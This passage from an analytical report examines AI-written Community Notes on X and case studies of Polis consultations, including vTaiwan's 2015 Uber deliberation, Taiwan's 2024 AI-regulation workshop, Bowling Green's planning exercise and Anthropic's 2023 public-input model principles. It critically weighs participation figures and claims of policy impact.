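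The second problem was that an accurate, neutrally worded note could still fail to win agreement. AI programs wrote some of the unsuccessful notes about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles, for instance. DiResta still values the consensus requirement because it can give corrections legitimacy among people who distrust officials. But the obstacle in such cases is disagreement among raters, and writing notes faster does not remove it. This may help explain why NewsGuard found so few notes on false midterm claims when AI was writing more notes than ever.

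DiResta also reports that X itself runs the six AI accounts that dominate Community Notes. An Indicator *Briefing* (2026) by DiResta carries the headline that X handed fact-checking to the crowd and "then it became the crowd". The worry is that X could set the agenda, because its program now selects which posts to write about for a large share of the notes that volunteers see, and its owner, Elon Musk, often spreads election rumours. The program could leave out a subject without blocking any notes.

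Miller and colleagues, on X's team, disclose their role and list the Community Writer's several accounts in its published code. They say it runs outside the company's internal systems, uses the same interface as everyone else, and has to meet the same tests and quotas. Raters can reject its notes, and people can still write about any post it ignores. Outsiders can also inspect its prompts and much of its training code, which is more than they can do with most commercial AI systems.

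These safeguards help prevent X from forcing its own notes onto posts, but they do not remove its advantages over other writers. The company's models can search all public posts on X, including statements by election officials, whereas DiResta would have to pay for that access. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons do not account for the cost of running each program.

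## Case reports from Polis deliberations

Outsiders have studied Polis far less than Community Notes, so most of the evidence on its results comes from reports on single consultations. Taiwan's 2015 consultation on Uber is the best documented, and Small and colleagues describe it as their first chance to test Polis on a large scale in national policymaking.

### Uber in Taiwan, 2015

In 2014, protesters known as the Sunflower Movement occupied government buildings in Taiwan over a trade agreement with China. The government then asked activists for help in consulting the public, and g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, built vTaiwan. This process combined online discussion with in-person meetings and used Polis as one of its tools. vTaiwan had previously relied on working groups that included every domestic party to a dispute, but Tang said this method did not work for Uber.

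Facilitators invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and bought Facebook ads to reach men and women in different parts of the country. They stopped recruiting when they thought enough people had joined to gauge public opinion. Small and colleagues say that turnout matched or exceeded that of many traditional polls. However, people chose whether to take part, and a poll's accuracy depends more on random sampling than on size.

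Published accounts disagree about how many people took part. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, counted 1,737 participants, 47,539 votes and 196 statements. Small and colleagues report close to 2,000 participants, of whom 1,238 remained after the software dropped those with fewer than seven votes. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports 3,000, and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung more than 4,500. Moats and Tseng's count is probably the most reliable because they worked from daily voting records. Their figures imply about 27 votes per person, which conflicts with the average of fewer than 11 mentioned earlier.

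#### Two camps, or a spectrum?

Voting officially opened on 15 July. Polis found four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second and two from the third day onward. Small and colleagues describe these two groups as supporters and opponents of Uber. After a few days, opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018). Moats and Tseng found that the pro-Uber group was larger by the end, in mid-August. The balance evidently depended on who had joined by a given day, so it is weak evidence of opinion in Taiwan as a whole.

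Moats and Tseng doubt that the participants were best described as two camps. The facilitators had asked a yes-or-no question: whether UberX needed to follow the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies. Many "anti-Uber" participants liked its prices and flexible jobs, and many "pro-Uber" ones wanted it to carry insurance and obey local rules. The two groups merge into each other in the researchers' diagram, but it leaves out disagree votes, which makes people look closer together than they were.

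They also suspect that showing people two distinct groups may have hardened the division. Statements simply for or against Uber became more common slightly after the software settled on two groups. This timing fits their suspicion, but the votes may already have been moving that way.

#### What both groups supported

MIT Technology Review reports that members of each group, to attract more support, began to post statements that everyone could accept, on matters such as safety and insurance. They refined these statements until seven had almost universal approval. One of the seven, "The government should set up a fair regulatory regime", is too vague to implement, but others were more specific, such as proposals to register private passenger vehicles and to let drivers join more than one fleet.

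The records support this story only in part. On 30 June, two weeks before voting opened, a moderator entered statements that Uber drivers should have insurance and that taxi and Uber drivers should be able to work for different companies. Voters approved these ideas, but the organisers had supplied them. Later contributions did not steadily converge either. Moats and Tseng found praise for Uber, then criticism of its pricing, then more praise.

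Moderators also removed about half of the statements, leaving 98. Small and colleagues say that the removed statements were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and that they advised strict limits because Polis could not yet prioritise which statements to show. The seven statements with almost universal approval were about 7% of the 98.

On the second day, participants submitted several long complaints that the government was failing to enforce its own order against Uber. The moderator deleted them, and Moats and Tseng think the same moderator probably wrote the shorter statement that replaced them, which said that the government should try to suspend Uber's business and that citizens did not have to express opinions on the matter. By the end, this statement had more disagree votes than any other. Because of its wording, people may have been rejecting a suspension or the suggestion that nobody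 needed to consult them, so the result does not show how they felt about the original complaints.

#### The meeting and the new rules

On 27 August, officials from several ministries met academics, taxi companies and Uber. The facilitators presented six joint recommendations drawn from the Polis results and acknowledged that some conflicted. Shareable reports Tang's figure of 1,875 attendees, but at the end of the evening the host thanked nearly 200 people for watching online. The larger number may include everyone who opened the broadcast.

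The transport ministry and Uber drew opposite conclusions from the same votes. The ministry argued that Taiwan's taxi laws already provided the kind of regulation people wanted, while Uber argued that both opinion groups wanted new regulation for a new kind of service. Participants had agreed that regulation should be fair, but this left open whether Uber was a taxi company.

The meeting also produced information that voting could not. Almost everyone on Polis wanted drivers to be insured, but it emerged only under questioning that Uber's representatives had no policy to show. They promised to send one to the responsible minister's office. Uber's adviser indicated that professional licences were a smaller obstacle for its drivers than the requirement to buy new vehicles. A taxi company complained that it had to charge metered fares while Uber could raise its prices at busy times.

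Tang later listed two points of "ratified consensus". The first was that private cars dispatched through an app should be legal and need not be yellow, but that only yellow taxis could pick people up on the street. The second was that the government should support similar platforms run by cooperatives in underserved areas. The group could not agree whether that support should be research subsidies or tax incentives.

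Tang says the law now allows taxis in other colours and lets them charge more when demand is high, which addresses the taxi company's complaint. Rural cooperatives can use the same rules, and Uber operates as a registered taxi fleet that does not undercut metered fares. The settlement took years, and Uber suspended its service for about two months in 2017 after Taiwan sharply increased the fines for unlicensed transport.

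Several people and organisations contributed to this result.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question, writing the first statements and removing others | Facilitators |
| Grouping voters and showing where the groups agreed | Polis |
| Turning the results into recommendations | Facilitators and a legal research institute |
| Questioning Uber and setting out practical obstacles | Officials, taxi companies, academics and others at the meeting |
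| Changing the rules | The transport ministry |

Polis helped by showing that many opponents of Uber would accept it under certain conditions. Moats and Tseng, who are otherwise critical, also accept that the consensus contributed to the ministry's revision of several clauses. But the ministry already had to respond to a company operating outside its rules, so nobody can say what it would have done without Polis.

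### The claim that 80% of issues led to action

Articles about Polis often repeat that about 80% of the issues discussed on vTaiwan led to government action. MIT Technology Review attributes the figure to vTaiwan's own website, which in August 2018 counted 26 cases and said that 80% had resulted in "decisive government action". That would be about 21 cases. The article does not explain what counted as decisive action or who decided.

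For about four years, Taiwan's finance ministry had wanted to legalise online alcohol sales, but merchants, internet companies and groups worried about children could not agree on the rules. In March 2016, about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan. They recommended that only a few platforms should sell alcohol, that customers should pay by credit card, and that they should collect their purchases from convenience stores, where staff could check their age. The government put these proposals into a draft bill by late April.

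A new president took office that year, and the administration withdrew all pending bills, including this one, which never became law. The case counts as a success only if "action" means drafting a bill rather than changing the rules.

Even with a clear definition, the figure would lack a comparison. Ministries may bring an issue to vTaiwan because they already intend to legislate, as the finance ministry did on alcohol. To estimate what the consultations added, researchers would need to know how often similar issues led to action without a consultation.

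Later accounts have overstated vTaiwan's effect on legislation. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Noveck writes that people helped to craft 26 pieces of national legislation, and *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* also credits vTaiwan with contributing to 26. But 26 was the number of cases on vTaiwan's website in 2018, and even by vTaiwan's own count, about a fifth of them had led to no decisive action.

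The usually cited total of 200,000 participants across 26 cases works out to about 7,700 per case, but the Uber consultation had 1,737 voters and the one on alcohol about 450. The total probably includes many people who followed a discussion without voting.

#### Why vTaiwan lost influence

The government never had to follow vTaiwan's recommendations. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth" in 2018. Noveck, who studies public participation in lawmaking, later quoted Hsu as saying that the platform had not been used for any major decision since 2018 and that legislators did not take it seriously. Noveck concludes that vTaiwan's early success did not lead to lasting public participation in policymaking.

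vTaiwan was also limited in the subjects it covered. Participedia counts about thirty issues in total, and the administration that took office in 2016 kept vTaiwan to the digital economy. Chia-liang Kao, a co-founder of g0v, argued that the government should also have tried it on pensions and labour reform. Kao warned that if officials ignore recommendations, a consultation can become "openwashing", which gives only the appearance of transparency.

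The decline may partly reflect a move into government. By January 2020, a network of civil servants using a process modelled on vTaiwan had handled 60 cases, about two a month. Taiwan's official petition site, Join, also uses Polis, and its users are older and less technically minded than vTaiwan's. An agency that agrees to take part must answer each point of a petition with more than 5,000 signatures, but it can reject the proposal.

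More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal on Join to cane people convicted of drunk driving, sexual assault or child abuse. One group supported caning, another opposed it, and a third thought it was too mild. The consensus statements were about preventing these crimes, and by August 2018 legislators were considering alcohol locks and the confiscation of drunk drivers' cars. MIT Technology Review infers that people had decided caning was the wrong question. They may equally have disagreed about caning as much as before while agreeing about prevention. The preventive measures are useful under either explanation, but opponents moved closer together only if the first is right.

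According to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, volunteers now run vTaiwan without direct government support and use it to test new methods.

### Taiwan's workshop on AI regulation, 2024

In December 2024, vTaiwan and the organisation that manages Taiwan's internet addresses asked what the country should consider when regulating AI. They wanted to gather opinions for a proposed basic law. By 17 December, 104 people had voted on Polis, which sorted them into five opinion groups.

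That is about 21 people per group, so one person's vote could change a group's estimated agreement with a statement by roughly four percentage points. The organisers did not collect demographic data, and the paper about the event does not give the share of statements that all five groups supported.

Three days later, 44 people who had signed up attended a workshop in Taipei. The organisers chose the five statements that had most divided the Polis voters. Participants rated each one from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), heard from people with different views, and rated it again.

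Opinions moved most clearly on whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes, where the average rose from −0.17 to +0.69. On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53.1% of participants changed their answer, and the average fell from −0.03 to −0.34. Since no more than 44 people took part, 53.1% must be 17 out of 32, so some attendees apparently did not answer both times. Only 30% changed their minds about whether to leave AI's effects on industry to the market.

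The researchers also report that polarisation fell and consensus grew, but they define each measure in two ways. In the methods section, the polarisation index is the standard deviation of the answers divided by their range. This ratio can hardly exceed 0.5, yet the reported values include 0.75 and 0.95. These fit the definition given with the results, which is the standard deviation after the discussion divided by the standard deviation before it.

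On that reading, the spread of answers shrank by 25% on disclosure and by 5% on leaving matters to the market. The consensus scores imply that it also shrank by about 11% on whether developers should be accountable for harm and by 8% on stereotypes. People therefore moved closer together on average, though only slightly on most statements. On disclosure, they moved closer by becoming more opposed to a proposal that had started with almost equal support and opposition.

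This change cannot be credited to Polis. The software helped to choose the topics, but participants changed their ratings after talking in person, and Polis is designed not to let participants talk to one another. Some of those at the workshop had never voted on Polis, and many Polis voters did not attend, so the workshop cannot show whether opinions changed among the 104.

The discussion may not have caused all of the change either. The study had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion in between. Participants could see the room's votes as they came in, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have pulled people towards the prevailing opinion. The researchers had also helped design the process they were evaluating.

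Participants said they had learned new perspectives, with an average score of 1.60 on a scale from −2 to +2. They gave the event a lower score, 1.13, for building consensus. They were not asked how they felt about people on the other side. The paper appeared two months later, too early to trace any statement into the law.

### Bowling Green, 2018 and 2025

In 2018, the American Assembly, a public policy institute, ran a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, with the local newspaper. About 2,000 people took part and submitted nearly 900 statements on how to improve the area. The conversation is now well known as test data, including for the language-model summaries discussed earlier, but there is little public evidence that it led to any decisions.

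A much larger exercise followed in early 2025, when the surrounding county was preparing a 25-year plan. Nearly 8,000 residents took part over about a month and cast more than a million votes on 3,940 ideas. Volunteers had removed repetitive, off-topic or obscene submissions. Jigsaw, the Google unit whose classifiers scored posts in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, used language models to sort and summarise the results.

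More than 80% of voters agreed with each of 2,370 ideas, or 60% of the total. This is remarkable for a county with ordinary political divisions. Unlike group-informed consensus, however, this figure measures overall agreement, which can be high even when a small group unanimously rejects an idea.

Gelauff found that people also tend to submit ideas that others like. Voting for an improvement does not commit anyone to paying for it, either. Some popular ideas were specific enough to act on, such as attracting more medical specialists so that residents need not travel to Nashville. Other ideas that divided residents more, such as legalising recreational marijuana, would have been a harder test of whether Polis could find a compromise.

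Agree votes do not show priorities, so the county still had to choose among 2,370 popular ideas. Officials will make those choices over many years, so it is too early to say how much the exercise affected the plan. The published results cover what residents want for the county, not whether they came to think better of their political opponents.

### Anthropic's principles for a language model, 2023

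In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to write principles for how a language model should behave. They recruited about 1,000 Americans through a survey company, aiming for a sample that resembled the population in age, gender, income and region. This avoided much of the self-selection in the other cases, though they also screened for some familiarity with AI.

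Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per participant. Polis found two opinion groups, but most statements had support from both. The organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, rewrote popular ones as instructions, and trained an experimental model to follow them. Statements that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, or the reverse, were left out because they lacked enough support from both groups.

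The outcome is easier to trace here than in a public consultation because the organisers controlled what happened next. The resulting model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias in tests. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to those it used for its Claude 3 models. The exercise shows that members of the public can produce usable instructions with Polis. It provides no evidence about hostility between the opinion groups, because the organisers did not ask participants how they regarded the other group.

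### Whose voices and which failures are missing

Except for Anthropic's paid sample, the participants in these cases largely selected themselves. People who distrust the government or have little time are less likely to join a consultation, and the views of those who stay away don't appear in the results. The software can give a small opinion group equal weight only if some of its members take part. Small and colleagues also report that the full opinion map engages some audiences, typically younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology, but puts others off.

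Collecting basic demographic information would show which groups were missing, though it would make participants somewhat less anonymous. Inviting a random sample alongside the open conversation would be better still, because organisers could then check whether the statements that won support among volunteers also won it among people who would not have joined on their own.

Promoters of these projects wrote much of the case literature. Small and colleagues developed Polis, Tang helped to run vTaiwan and later joined the government, and Jigsaw and Anthropic reported on their own projects. They know details that outsiders don't, and Small and colleagues are frank about several weaknesses. But their accounts can be out of date. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* describes a process that a government office runs and that the relevant officials must take part in, whereas People Powered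 describes one that volunteers run without direct state support.

The published cases are also probably better than average. Only a handful of the thousands of Polis conversations tied to policymaking appear repeatedly in articles. A consultation that attracts few people or ends in a report nobody reads seldom becomes a case study. Small and colleagues mention that some smaller communities failed to attract enough participants, but do not say how many.

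Researchers could correct for this by drawing a random sample of past conversations and asking the organisers what happened afterwards. Gelauff's collection of voting records would be a reasonable starting point, although it too may leave out some of the least successful conversations. The sample would give a much better estimate than vTaiwan's 80% of how often Polis leads to action.

Public bodies in Finland and the Netherlands have more recently adapted Polis for their own consultations, but there does not appear to be a published evaluation from 2025 or 2026 that compares the results with what would have happened otherwise.

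No one appears to have published a randomised test of whether taking part in Polis changes how people feel about their opponents, or even a survey of those feelings before and after. Venkat's randomised trial compared summaries of opinion, not the effects of taking part. Broad support for a statement does not establish that feelings have improved. At the Uber meeting, after weeks of voting had identified common ground, one participant angrily accused the company's representatives of treating people like idiots.

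A test would be fairly easy to run because Polis already lets organisers hide the opinion map, show a simple summary of divisive and popular statements, or show the full map with its groups. According to Small and colleagues, no study had measured how these settings affect behaviour. Organisers could randomly assign participants to these settings, add a group that answers the surveys without using Polis, and ask everyone to rate the other side on a feeling thermometer before the conversation and some weeks after it. The comparison would also test Moats and Tseng's suspicion that showing people two camps worsens the division.
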